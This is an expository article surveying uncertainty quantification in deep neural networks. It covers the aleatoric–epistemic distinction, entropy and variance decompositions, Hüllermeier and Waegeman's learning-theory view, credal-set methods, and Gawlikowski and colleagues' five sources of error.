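# Surveys of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks: Data and Model Uncertainty, the Methods Compared and the Disputed Taxonomy

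## The two kinds of uncertainty and how they are computed

Uncertainty quantification in deep learning studies how far one can rely on an individual prediction of a neural network. A network that classifies medical scans or satellite images returns an answer for every image, even one that is blurred or shows something absent from its training data. Researchers therefore try to estimate how likely each answer is to be wrong, and why. Most of them distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. *Aleatoric* or data uncertainty comes from noise, ambiguity or missing information in the data, and the literature usually calls it irreducible. *Epistemic* or model uncertainty comes from what the network has not learned, and more data or a better model should reduce it.

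Several long surveys organise the field around this division. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) introduced it for machine learning as a whole, and *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (Gawlikowski, Njieutcheu Tassi and colleagues, 2021) applied it to deep networks. More recently, *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith and colleagues, 2025) criticised existing discussions of the division as incoherent. The surveys and their critics still use the same few pieces of probability theory, which start from the output of an ordinary classifier.

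### Why a high softmax probability is not knowledge

A neural network is a function with a large number of adjustable parameters, its weights. Training changes the weights step by step until the outputs agree as well as possible with the known answers for a set of examples. In a classifier the last layer produces one raw score, a logit, for each class. The softmax function converts the $K$ scores $z_1,\dots,z_K$ into positive numbers that add up to 1:

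$$\mathrm{softmax}(z)_j = \frac{\exp(z_j)}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\exp(z_k)}$$

With a score of 2 for "cat" and 0 for "dog", the output is 88% cat and 12% dog. Gawlikowski and colleagues treat such an output as an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty. If the animal in the photograph is too small to make out, a well-trained network should give something near 50/50. The output contains no estimate of epistemic uncertainty. The formula that converts scores to percentages depends only on the differences between the scores, so adding 10 to both leaves the percentages unchanged. The conversion therefore discards any information the scores may have held about how well the image fits any class.

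Their example is a network trained on cats and dogs that receives a picture of a bird. The bird's features fit the class "cat" badly, but they may fit "dog" even worse, and the softmax then puts most of the probability on "cat". The bird is an *out-of-distribution input*, meaning one unlike the training data. In networks with the common ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive values unchanged, the softmax probability can even rise as the input moves further from the training data. These networks are piecewise linear, so the gaps between the class scores can keep growing far from the training data.

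Much smaller departures from the training data can also cause confident errors. Gawlikowski and colleagues show a small network for classifying handwritten digits that gives high probability to the wrong digit when the image is rotated, for example confusing a 3 with an 8. Networks can also be confidently wrong about unaltered images. Hüllermeier and Waegeman reproduce two test photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, that the network EfficientNet misclassifies as "typewriter keyboard" with 83% probability and "stone wall" with 88%.

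*Calibration* is the agreement between stated confidence and observed accuracy, so about 70% of the predictions made with 70% confidence should be correct. But a calibrated percentage doesn't show whether the uncertainty comes from the data or the model. Suppose a classifier has fitted its training examples too closely and puts every test image in class A with probability 1, although half of the images belong to class B. A correction after training can lower the output to 0.5, which matches the classifier's accuracy. Gawlikowski and colleagues note that this 0.5 looks like ambiguity in the images, although the fault lies in the model.

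### Averaging over plausible weights

The softmax output of one network reflects one setting of the weights. Because the initial weights and the order of the examples vary randomly between training runs, a second run on the same data will end at different weights, which may fit the examples about equally well. The two networks can then give quite different probabilities on a new input. The Bayesian approach treats the weights, written $\theta$, as unknown and keeps a probability distribution over them instead of a single best value.

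This requires a *prior*, $p(\theta)$, which expresses how plausible each setting of the weights is before anyone looks at the data. A common choice is a bell curve around zero, under which very large weights are improbable. The training data $D$ then change these plausibilities according to Bayes' theorem:

$$p(\theta \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)}{p(D)}$$

The factor $p(D\mid\theta)$, the likelihood, is the probability of the observed training answers if the weights were $\theta$. Weight settings become more plausible if they make those answers probable and less plausible if they don't. The resulting distribution, $p(\theta\mid D)$, is the *posterior*. With little data, many very different settings remain plausible, and the posterior usually narrows as data accumulate.

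For a new input $x$, the *predictive distribution* over the possible labels $y$ is an average over this posterior:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, \theta)\,p(\theta \mid D)\,d\theta$$

The integral averages the softmax outputs of every plausible network, weighting each network by its plausibility. Nobody can compute it exactly for a large network, because the denominator $p(D)$ in Bayes' theorem itself involves every possible setting of the weights. In practice, one uses a limited number $M$ of settings. *Monte Carlo dropout* obtains them from a single trained network by switching off a random selection of its units on each of $M$ passes. An *ensemble* consists of $M$ networks trained separately on the same task, typically from different random starting points. Either method yields $M$ probability vectors per input, one for each *member*, and their mean serves as the predictive distribution.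 How well a handful of members represents the posterior affects every quantity computed from them.

### The standard definitions and their origin

Most papers distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty by whether additional information can reduce them. Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare two questions with the same possible answers. The first is whether a coin will land heads or tails, and even the best model of the coin gives only probabilities. The second is whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may be just as unsure about this, but a dictionary removes the doubt. The uncertainty about the coin is aleatoric and the uncertainty about the word is epistemic.

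*JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating the two kinds of uncertainty jointly, uses the usual machine learning definitions. Aleatoric uncertainty is the randomness in the process that generates the data, such as wrong labels or overlap between classes, and more samples of the same sort do not reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance of that process. Someone who knew the exact probability of every class for a given input would have no epistemic uncertainty about it, even if several classes remained possible. *JUCAL* adds, as many other papers do not, that in practice one can reduce aleatoric uncertainty by changing the problem, for example by measuring an additional feature of each input.

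The terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" are older than machine learning. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) explains that "aleatoric" comes from the Latin *alea*, dice, and "epistemic" from the Greek *episteme*, knowledge. Drawing on the philosopher Ian Hacking, Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023) trace the pair in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* to two notions of probability used between the times of Pascal and Laplace: the stable frequency of an event and a degree of belief.

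In the 1990s, engineers used the words "aleatory" and "epistemic" to sort the unknowns in risk assessments. *Characterization of subjective uncertainty in the 1996 performance assessment* describes how analysts did this for the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a nuclear-waste repository in the United States. They classified the disruptions that might occur at the site over a regulatory period of 10,000 years as aleatory, and their inability to settle on unique values for many of the inputs as epistemic.

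Earthquake engineers also distinguished aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, and the distinction was soon questioned. In the National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty*, a panel reviewing the methods of the US Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee found the classification ambiguous because it depends on the model. An analyst can treat earthquakes in a region as random events or model individual faults whose number and location are uncertain. The total uncertainty about future earthquakes is much the same either way, but far more of it is epistemic in the fault model. The panel also gave the example of a coin flip, where the uncertainty is all aleatoric before the flip and all epistemic afterwards, while the result is still hidden, even though a rational person would accept the same bets both times.

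Machine learning researchers were using the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" by 2012, but Bickford Smith and colleagues date their popularity from work by Yarin Gal and coauthors in 2016 and 2017. Later surveys repeat the definitions in Kendall and Gal's *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (2017), which defines epistemic uncertainty as "uncertainty which can be explained away given enough data". Aleatoric uncertainty is noise in the observations, such as sensor noise or motion noise, and collecting more data does not reduce it. Gawlikowski and colleagues use the same wording, writing that data uncertainties "cannot be explained away". Kendall and Gal cite two engineers, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, for the division. In Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's *Aleatory or epistemic?* (2009), the label depends on whether the modeller sees a possibility of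 reducing the uncertainty.

Epistemic uncertainty has a narrower meaning in deep learning than it had in the engineering literature of the 1990s. Gruber and colleagues point out that in the earlier literature, the missing knowledge could include expert judgement, additional variables and the correct class of model. Deep-learning researchers commonly assume that a large network is flexible enough to represent the true relation between inputs and outputs, so only the right weights are unknown and the remedy is more training data. The usual formulas for epistemic uncertainty use this narrower meaning, since they measure only how much the predictions vary across plausible weights.

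### Splitting the entropy

For a classifier the usual measure of uncertainty is entropy. The entropy of a probability vector $p$ over $K$ classes, in bits, is

$$H(p) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log_2 p_k$$

It is zero when one class has all the probability. With two classes it reaches its maximum of 1 bit at 50/50. Let $p_m$ be the output of member $m$ and $\bar p$ the mean of the $M$ outputs. The *total uncertainty* is $H(\bar p)$. Since $\bar p$ is an average, the factor in front of the logarithm can be written out member by member:

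$$H(\bar p) = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\sum_{k} p_{m,k}\log_2 \bar p_k$$

Replacing $\log_2 \bar p_k$ by $\log_2 p_{m,k} - \log_2 (p_{m,k}/\bar p_k)$, which is the same number, then gives

$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} H(p_m) \;+\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\sum_{k} p_{m,k}\log_2\frac{p_{m,k}}{\bar p_k}$$

The average of the members' entropies is the uncertainty that would remain if one knew which member was right, and researchers treat it as the aleatoric part. The rest of the total entropy is the average divergence of the members' predictions from their mean prediction. It is never negative, and it is zero only if all members give identical probabilities. This second part is the *mutual information* between the label and the weights, which is how much one expects to learn about the weights from seeing the true label. It is the standard measure of epistemic uncertainty.

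An example with two networks and two classes shows the effect. If both networks give 50/50, the mean is 50/50 and the total uncertainty is 1 bit. Each network's entropy is also 1 bit, so all of the uncertainty is aleatoric. If one network gives 99/1 and the other 1/99, the mean is still 50/50 and the total is still 1 bit, but each network's entropy is only about 0.08 bits. The remaining 0.92 bits or so are epistemic. Someone who saw only the averaged output could not tell the two cases apart. The table adds two more cases.

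| Network A | Network B | Mean | Total (bits) | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 50/50 | 50/50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 99/1 | 1/99 | 50/50 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 90/10 | 50/50 | 70/30 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.15 |
| 99/1 | 99/1 | 99/1 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

The bottom row shows a weakness of the method. If every member classifies the bird as "cat" with 99% probability, both parts of the uncertainty are close to zero, and the mistake can't be detected from them. Gawlikowski and colleagues warn of this case, in which all members give high probability to the same wrong class.

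They also list other measures of the spread between members, which need not be terms in the sum. One is the divergence in the opposite direction, from the mean to each member. For the pair 99/1 and 1/99, it is about 2.33 bits, more than twice the total entropy, so it cannot be a share of the total.

The mathematics goes back to Dennis Lindley's 1956 work on the design of experiments, and Bickford Smith and colleagues credit a 2017 paper by Gal and coauthors with attaching the labels "aleatoric" and "epistemic" to these terms. Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, observe that the identity follows directly from the chain rule of entropy, and count it among the most influential frameworks in the field. Nobody disputes the identity, but the labels are disputed. Bickford Smith and colleagues regard the two terms as only estimators of reducible and irreducible uncertainty,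 and *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that the mutual-information term is not in general the part that vanishes with more training data.

### Splitting the variance

In regression the network predicts a number, for example the distance to an object, and variance takes the place of entropy. Each member $m$ now has two outputs, a mean $\mu_m$ and a variance $\sigma_m^2$ for the noise around it. Depeweg and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, set out this version alongside the entropy version. It rests on the law of total variance:

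$$\mathrm{Var}(y) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \sigma_m^2}_{\text{aleatoric}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \mu_m^2 - \Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \mu_m\Big)^2}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The law follows from writing variance as the mean of the square minus the square of the mean. For a single member, the mean of $y^2$ is $\sigma_m^2+\mu_m^2$. Averaging this over the members and subtracting the square of the overall mean gives the formula.

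An ensemble of three networks might predict means of 10, 12 and 14 with variances of 1, 1 and 4. The aleatoric part is the average variance, $(1+1+4)/3 = 2$. The epistemic part is the average squared distance of the means from their overall mean of 12, $(4+0+4)/3 \approx 2.67$. The total variance is about 4.67, a standard deviation of roughly 2.2. If all three networks predicted a mean of 12 and kept their variances, the total variance would fall to 2.

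No training set contains the correct value of $\sigma^2$ for each input. Kendall and Gal obtain it indirectly, with a loss function that for one example with true value $y$ is

$$\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{1}{2}\log \sigma^2$$

A larger $\sigma^2$ reduces the squared-error term of the loss but increases the logarithmic term. For a given squared error, the loss is smallest when $\sigma^2$ equals that squared error, so over many similar examples the predicted variance settles near the typical squared error. This also reduces the influence of noisy examples on training. However, $\sigma^2$ reflects the network's errors on its training data, whatever their cause, so it measures noise only to the extent that the predicted mean is right.

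Kendall and Gal then checked whether the two parts behave as defined. Their main test used Make3D, which has 400 training and 134 test photographs with laser-measured depths. They trained networks on a quarter, half and all of the training images, computed the epistemic part by Monte Carlo dropout with 50 passes, and repeated the measurement on indoor scenes from another dataset, NYUv2.

| Training data | Test data | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance |
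|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter of Make3D | Make3D | 0.506 | 7.73 |
| Half of Make3D | Make3D | 0.521 | 4.38 |
| All of Make3D | Make3D | 0.485 | 2.78 |
| Quarter of Make3D | NYUv2 | 0.388 | 15.0 |
| All of Make3D | NYUv2 | 0.461 | 4.87 |

The epistemic variance falls by almost two thirds as the training set grows fourfold, while the aleatoric variance barely changes. On the unfamiliar indoor scenes, only the epistemic variance is higher. This pattern is expected from the definitions, and Kendall and Gal concluded that aleatoric uncertainty does not increase for inputs unlike the training data.

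Their classification experiment, in which networks labelled every pixel of road scenes from the CamVid dataset, fits that conclusion less well. When the network trained on all the road scenes was given indoor scenes, its epistemic measure rose almost ninefold, but its aleatoric entropy also more than doubled, from 0.111 to 0.264. More road scenes in training did not lower the epistemic measure on the indoor images, which was 0.0109 with a quarter of the data and 0.0118 with all of it. Kendall and Gal also reported that the two measures, each modelled alone, ranked the pixels by reliability in nearly the same order. Bickford Smith and colleagues have since singled out both the table of results and the claim about unfamiliar inputs as misleading, because such behaviour is not guaranteed in general.

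### What the split is for

The source of the uncertainty may make no difference when one has to act on a prediction at once, as with the bets on the coin. It matters when one can also withhold the prediction and pass the case to a person, choose which new examples to label, or flag an input as unfamiliar. Gruber and colleagues cite experiments from 2022 in which labelling the inputs with the highest epistemic uncertainty improved a classifier more than selecting inputs at random or by entropy, while labelling inputs with high aleatoric uncertainty did not help. In 2025, Bickford Smith and colleagues still considered the mutual-information term useful for choosing examples, but suboptimal when the aim is better predictions, because it favours examples that are informative about the weights, and much of that information is irrelevant to the predictions one needs.

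## Hüllermeier and Waegeman: uncertainty defined by learning theory

The entropy and variance formulas start from a given collection of plausible networks. Hüllermeier and Waegeman instead start by defining the best possible prediction, and then the ways a trained model can fall short of it. Their 2021 survey in *Machine Learning* covers many kinds of learning method, not only deep networks, and concerns the uncertainty of single predictions. For example, a patient wants to know how far to trust one test result, and the test's average accuracy is a poor guide to that.

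### Three predictors and the gaps between them

A learner in their setting receives examples, each consisting of an input $x$ and an outcome $y$, that come independently from one unknown distribution $P$. The learner selects a hypothesis $h$, a rule for predicting outcomes from inputs. The candidates form the *hypothesis space* $\mathcal H$, for instance all straight-line classifiers or all weight settings of one network. A loss function $\ell(y,\hat y)$ gives the cost of predicting $\hat y$ when the outcome is $y$, and the *risk* $R(h)$ is the expected loss of $h$ under $P$. The scheme then needs three predictors:

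$$f^*(x)=\arg\min_{\hat y}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(y,\hat y)\mid x\big],\qquad h^*=\arg\min_{h\in\mathcal H}R(h),\qquad \hat h=\arg\min_{h\in\mathcal H}\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \ell(h(x_i),y_i)$$

The *pointwise Bayes predictor* $f^*$ makes the best possible prediction at every input, which requires full knowledge of $P$. The best hypothesis $h^*$ has the lowest risk of any member of $\mathcal H$. The learned hypothesis $\hat h$ has the lowest average loss on the $N$ training examples.

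Aleatoric uncertainty remains even with $f^*$, because the same input can lead to different outcomes. The difference between $f^*$ and $h^*$ comes from the choice of hypothesis space, and Hüllermeier and Waegeman call it *model uncertainty*. The difference between $h^*$ and $\hat h$ comes from limited data, and they call it *approximation uncertainty*. Both are epistemic. These names can be confusing because deep-learning papers often use "model uncertainty" for all epistemic uncertainty, and learning theory textbooks use "approximation error" for the difference between $f^*$ and $h^*$.

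A linear classifier on a curved boundary shows all three. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over a rectangle, with $x_1$ between −1 and 1 and $x_2$ between 0 and 1. Above the curve $x_2 = 0.25 + 0.5x_1^2$, 90% of the points are positive, and below it 90% are negative. The pointwise Bayes predictor follows the curve and is wrong 10% of the time. If $\mathcal H$ contains only straight lines, the best one is the horizontal line $x_2 = 0.375$, which disagrees with the curve on one eighth of the rectangle. It is wrong 90% of the time in that eighth, so its overall error rate is 20%. A learner with few examples will fit some other line, say $x_2 = 0.375 + 0.3x_1$.

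| Predictor | Error rate | Increase | Source of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curve ($f^*$) | 10% | 10 points | Aleatoric |
| Best line ($h^*$) | 20% | 10 points | Model uncertainty |
| Learned line ($\hat h$) | 24% | 4 points | Approximation uncertainty |

The same holds for individual inputs. At the point (0, 0.9) all three predictors give "positive", but the label still has a 10% chance of being negative. The point (0, 0.3) lies above the curve, but both lines put it in the negative class. More data would not correct this, because even the best line is wrong there. At (−0.8, 0.3) only the learned line gives a different class from the curve, so more data should help. Errors can also cancel. At (0.8, 0.5) the best line gives a different class from the curve, while the learned line gives the same class as the curve by accident.

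Measuring the distance between $f^*$ and $h^*$ would require judging which of many hypothesis spaces is right. Hüllermeier and Waegeman consider this infeasible in practice, and most of the methods they survey assume that $\mathcal H$ contains $f^*$. For deep networks, they share the common view that the hypothesis space is flexible enough that $h^* \approx f^*$ "can safely be assumed". Later experiments on model bias have cast doubt on this assumption. Hüllermeier and Waegeman are more cautious in their conclusion, where they describe misspecified models as a common problem that researchers shouldn't ignore.

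### Why the split depends on the setup

Hüllermeier and Waegeman caution that aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty "should not be seen as absolute notions". In their example, two classes overlap along a single feature, so inputs where they overlap are aleatorically uncertain. Adding a second feature separates the same points cleanly, so the uncertainty can be resolved.

In the rectangle, too, a third measurement, $x_3$, might show which points carry the minority label on their side of the curve. The lowest possible error rate would then fall from 10% to zero, because the apparent noise was due to missing information. However, the learner would have to find a boundary in three dimensions from the same number of examples. According to Hüllermeier and Waegeman, adding features generally lowers aleatoric uncertainty and raises epistemic uncertainty, because the model becomes harder to fit and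 needs more data. A feature unrelated to the outcome would make the model harder to fit without lowering aleatoric uncertainty.

Uncertainty is therefore "irreducible" only while the inputs, the possible outcomes, the hypothesis space and the distribution $P$ stay fixed. A confidence interval for a coin's bias, estimated from a run of tosses, is worthless if someone may swap the coin between tosses. $P$ also changes in some practical classification problems, where old classes disappear and new ones emerge over time.

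### Sets of hypotheses and distributions over them

A learner can express uncertainty about $h^*$ with a set of candidate hypotheses or a probability distribution over them. *Version space learning* is the purest case of the first approach. It assumes that the training labels contain no noise and that $\mathcal H$ contains the true rule, so a single mistake on the training data eliminates a hypothesis. The remaining hypotheses form the version space.

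Suppose a disease is present whenever a blood marker exceeds an unknown threshold. If a patient with a value of 2 is healthy and one with a value of 5 is ill, the threshold could be anywhere between 2 and 5. Every threshold in that range classifies a new patient with a value of 6 as ill. For a patient with a value of 3, some thresholds give healthy and others give ill, so the prediction is the set {healthy, ill}. If a patient with a value of 4 turns out to be ill, the range shrinks to 2–4. All the uncertainty here is epistemic, and the size of the set measures it directly. But if a single patient is mislabelled, such as one with a value of 7 recorded as healthy, no threshold fits the data. Hüllermeier and Waegeman accept that the method has little practical use and value it as a limiting case.

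They also use it to show how strongly a learner's uncertainty depends on its hypothesis space. In one of their figures, every straight line that fits the training points classifies a new point as positive. When they also allow quadratic curves, some hypotheses that fit the same data classify it as negative. So a narrow hypothesis space can make a learner look certain. If the true boundary is curved, that certainty is misplaced, and comparing the lines that fit does not reveal this because they all agree.

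Bayesian inference replaces the set with a posterior distribution, which tolerates noise because a wrong prediction makes a hypothesis less probable instead of impossible. Hüllermeier and Waegeman mainly object that the predictive distribution no longer shows epistemic uncertainty, which is "averaged out".

### Two coins with the same probability

Hüllermeier and Waegeman use a coin as their example. Suppose one coin has never been tossed and another has landed heads in 500 of 1,000 tosses. With a uniform prior, which treats every chance of heads between 0 and 1 as equally plausible, the predicted probability of heads is 0.5 for both, so one cannot tell the coins apart from that number alone. Ten heads in a row would raise it to 0.92 for the untossed coin and to 0.505 for the other.

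The posterior itself does distinguish the two coins, since it is wide for one and narrow for the other. It is a *second-order distribution*, a distribution over probabilities, and the difficulty is turning its width into a number. Entropy doesn't work well, because it ignores where the probability lies. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give two densities with equal entropy, one concentrated near 0 and 1 and the other near 1/2. Variance is better, but it reaches its maximum when all the probability is at 0 and 1, not under the uniform distribution that is supposed to represent ignorance.

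The mutual-information term has a related problem. For the untossed coin it is 0.28 bits, so the entropy decomposition labels the other 0.72 bits aleatoric, although nobody has any evidence yet about how random the coin is. A 2014 method by Senge and coauthors, which Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe as the first in machine learning to argue explicitly for separating the two kinds, gives a different answer. It scores each possible chance of heads $\alpha$ by its likelihood $L(\alpha)$ relative to the best-fitting value. Heads is then plausible to the degree

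$$\pi(\text{heads})=\sup_{\alpha}\,\min\!\Big(\frac{L(\alpha)}{\max_{\alpha'} L(\alpha')},\ \max(2\alpha-1,\,0)\Big)$$

This is high if some well-supported value of $\alpha$ lies far above 1/2, and the formula for tails is symmetric. Epistemic uncertainty is the smaller of the two plausibilities, which is the degree to which both outcomes are plausible. Aleatoric uncertainty is 1 minus the larger, which is the degree to which neither outcome is plausible.

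| | Never tossed | 5 heads in 10 | 500 heads in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted probability of heads | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Central 95% of the posterior | 0.03–0.97 | 0.23–0.77 | 0.47–0.53 |
| Mutual-information term (bits) | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.0007 |
| Epistemic part, by plausibility | 1 | 0.41 | 0.07 |
| Aleatoric part, by plausibility | 0 | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| Range from a set of priors | 0–1 | 0.42–0.58 | 0.499–0.501 |

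Hüllermeier and Waegeman read the aleatoric score as a lower bound, the amount of randomness that the data have confirmed so far. A score of zero for the untossed coin therefore doesn't mean that its tosses are predictable.

They also doubt that a uniform prior can represent ignorance. If someone knows only that the side of a cube is between 1 and 2 metres long, a uniform distribution over the length gives a 50% chance that the side is shorter than 1.5 metres. That person is just as ignorant of the volume, but a uniform distribution over the volume, between 1 and 8 cubic metres, gives the same event a 34% chance.

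### Credal sets and the Bayesian reply

The last row of the table comes from a *credal set*, a set of probability distributions that usually also contains every mixture of its members. The learner keeps many priors instead of choosing one, and updates each by Bayes' theorem. Here each prior counts as two imaginary tosses, with any share of heads. After $k$ heads in $n$ real tosses, the probability of heads lies between $k/(n+2)$ and $(k+2)/(n+2)$. For the untossed coin, the range runs from 0 to 1, which represents ignorance without choosing a single probability. After 1,000 tosses, the range has narrowed almost to 0.5, so almost all the remaining uncertainty is due to chance.

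A classifier with a credal set can also return several classes. One class *dominates* another if it is more probable under every distribution in the set, and the classifier returns every class that no other class dominates. In a two-class problem with cats and dogs, it returns only "cat" if the probability of "cat" lies between 0.6 and 0.9, but both classes if that probability lies between 0.4 and 0.9.

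Hüllermeier and Waegeman report a Bayesian objection from the linguist Daniel Lassiter, which can be illustrated with the coin. Each prior in the table is worth only two tosses, but complete ignorance seems to call for every possible prior. One of these is worth a million imaginary heads and still predicts heads with a probability of 0.999 after the 1,000 real tosses. Another predicts tails just as strongly, so the range of predictions stays close to 0–1 however often anyone tosses the coin. Excluding the extreme priors solves this, but someone then has to choose a cutoff, and any sharp cutoff looks arbitrary. Lassiter prefers a hierarchical Bayesian model, which puts a probability distribution over the candidate priors instead of a sharp cutoff. Hüllermeier and Waegeman do not answer him directly, but in their discussion of uniform priors they note that hierarchical models still have difficulty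 representing ignorance.

Both sides therefore make assumptions. A Bayesian can also point out that the two coins look alike only after averaging, and that no one has to discard the posterior. This seems right, and it narrows the dispute to whether a distribution or a set better represents ignorance when there are hardly any data.

### Set-valued uncertainty in deep networks

Much of the recent work on credal sets in deep learning comes from a group around Kaizheng Wang and Fabio Cuzzolin. Wang, Cuzzolin and colleagues (2026) reviewed the field in *A Review of Uncertainty Representation and Quantification in Neural Networks*, published in *IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence*. *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty*, an experimental comparison by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), cites both that review and Hüllermeier and Waegeman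 for the approach's premise that a model generally needs a second-order representation to express epistemic uncertainty, because a single softmax vector leaves it out.

Manchingal, Bradley and colleagues (2025) base a research programme on this premise in *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models*. They compare a learner's situation to drawing from an unknown pack of cards. The chance of drawing the ace of spades is 1/52 if the pack is a complete standard deck, but it may have cards missing or contain duplicates, jokers or several decks. Bayesian inference must start from a definite prior over the possible packs, and when data are scarce that choice can bias the results for a long time. They add that evidence sometimes supports a group of classes without favouring any member, which ordinary probabilities can't express because they must divide the belief among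 the members. They don't want to abandon Bayesian methods, and they concede that hierarchical models can represent epistemic uncertainty, though these require a lot of computation in large problems.

The methods they favour differ in where the set comes from:

- A *credal wrapper* takes the outputs of an existing ensemble or Bayesian network and records the lowest and highest probability of each class.
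- *Credal deep ensembles*, which Wang, Cuzzolin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Credal Deep Ensembles for Uncertainty Quantification*, consist of networks trained to output a lower and an upper bound for each class directly.
- A *random-set network* assigns belief to groups of classes. It might give 0.6 to {cat} and 0.4 to {cat, dog}. The probability of "cat" then lies between 0.6 and 1, and splitting the shared 0.4 equally gives a single estimate of 0.8.
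- *Credal Bayesian deep learning* keeps a set of priors over the weights, as with the coin.

The computation required varies just as much. Ten classes give 1,023 possible groups, and ImageNet's 1,000 classes give about $10^{301}$, so a random-set network has to use a small selection of them. The number of corner points needed to describe a credal set can also grow exponentially. For the Bayesian variant, the experiments in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) used 10 Bayesian networks with different priors and drew 20 weight settings from each, for a total of 200 sets of weights, compared with one for an ordinary classifier.

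Manchingal and colleagues nevertheless argue that set-valued methods can need less computation than other methods. They measured several methods on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, using the same type of network for each.

| Method | Training, 100 passes over the data (minutes) | Prediction (milliseconds per image) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 85 | 1.9 |
| Bayesian, Laplace approximation | 108 | 7.1 |
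| Bayesian, function-space variational | 1,518 | 340 |
| Deep ensemble | 427 | 13,164 |
| Credal deep ensemble | 123 | 63 |
| Random-set network | 113 | 1.9 |

The random-set result is plausible, because such a network needs only one pass per image. The deep ensemble's prediction time of 13 seconds is less plausible. The ensemble took five times as long to train as one network, which suggests five members, and five passes should take about 10 milliseconds. The 13 seconds probably reflect the test setup more than the method. The credal deep ensemble's training time of 123 minutes is too short for five networks, so it may cover only one member.

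Claims of better uncertainty estimates face a similar difficulty. In 2024 Wang and colleagues reported that credal deep ensembles beat ordinary ensembles on accuracy, calibration and epistemic uncertainty estimation, but the networks in the two kinds of ensemble were trained differently, so the advantage could come from the training rather than the use of sets. The 2026 comparison by Wang and colleagues removes this ambiguity by treating the same collection of network outputs once as a distribution and once as a credal set, bounded by the lowest and highest probability of each class.

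Each representation then needs a measure of epistemic uncertainty. For the distribution, one option is the mutual-information term. For the credal set, one can take the difference between the highest and the lowest entropy of any distribution inside it, or the *generalised Hartley measure*, which with two classes is simply the width of the interval. Pairs of networks show how far these can diverge:

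| Outputs of the two networks | Mutual information | Entropy difference | Hartley measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99/1 and 1/99 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 70/30 and 30/70 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| 99/1 and 90/10 | 0.03 | 0.39 | 0.09 |
| 99/1 and 99/1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The entropy difference ranks the pair 99/1 and 90/10, which agrees on the class, as more uncertain than the pair 70/30 and 30/70, which doesn't. The Hartley measure reverses that order, although both measures start from the same kind of set. The bottom row also shows that a credal set built from an ensemble can't reveal an error that all the members share, because the set shrinks to a point when every member is confidently wrong.

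Wang and colleagues tested six underlying models, running each configuration ten times, and found that neither sets nor distributions were better under every measure. The differences were clearer in detecting out-of-distribution inputs than in tests where the model could decline to answer its most uncertain cases. This is good evidence against a general advantage for sets built from ensemble outputs. The comparison excluded networks trained from the start to predict bounds or sets, so whether those do better remains open.

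## Gawlikowski et al.: five sources of error and four families of methods

Gawlikowski and colleagues wrote their survey for readers who already know deep learning and want to attach uncertainty estimates to their own predictions. It appeared as a preprint in 2021 and in *Artificial Intelligence Review* in 2023. They follow the data from the outside world to the finished prediction and list what can go wrong along the way, whereas Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare a learned predictor with an ideal one. Gawlikowski and colleagues then sort the methods by how many networks they use and whether those networks behave randomly.

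### One satellite image and five sources of error

The survey's main example is a network that labels optical images of the ground as forest or settlement. Some of its errors come from *variability in real-world situations*. A forest looks different after rain than after a drought, its trees vary in type and colour, and clouds may cover part of it. No training set contains every combination, so the network often has to classify scenes under conditions missing from its training data.

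*Error and noise in measurement systems* are another source of uncertainty. The resolution may be too low to tell trees from roofs, the camera may move, or the instrument may record a quantity that can't distinguish the classes, as when a city and a forest have the same temperature. This source also includes wrong labels. In earth observation, people often assign labels from high-resolution images while the network receives low-resolution ones, so even a correct label may depend on details missing from the input.

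*Errors in the model structure* come from the designer's choices, such as the number of layers and parameters. A network with too few parameters can't fit the data, one with too many may memorise them, and deeper networks tend to be overconfident. *Errors in the training procedure* come from settings such as the learning rate and the stopping time, and from the random starting weights and order of the images. A training set with very few images of settlements also causes errors of this kind. The last source is *unknown data*, such as photographs of cows and pigs, which the trained network still classifies as "forest" or "settlement".

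Gawlikowski and colleagues count only measurement noise as data uncertainty. They assign the other four sources to model uncertainty, on the grounds that a better architecture, training process or training set could in theory reduce them.

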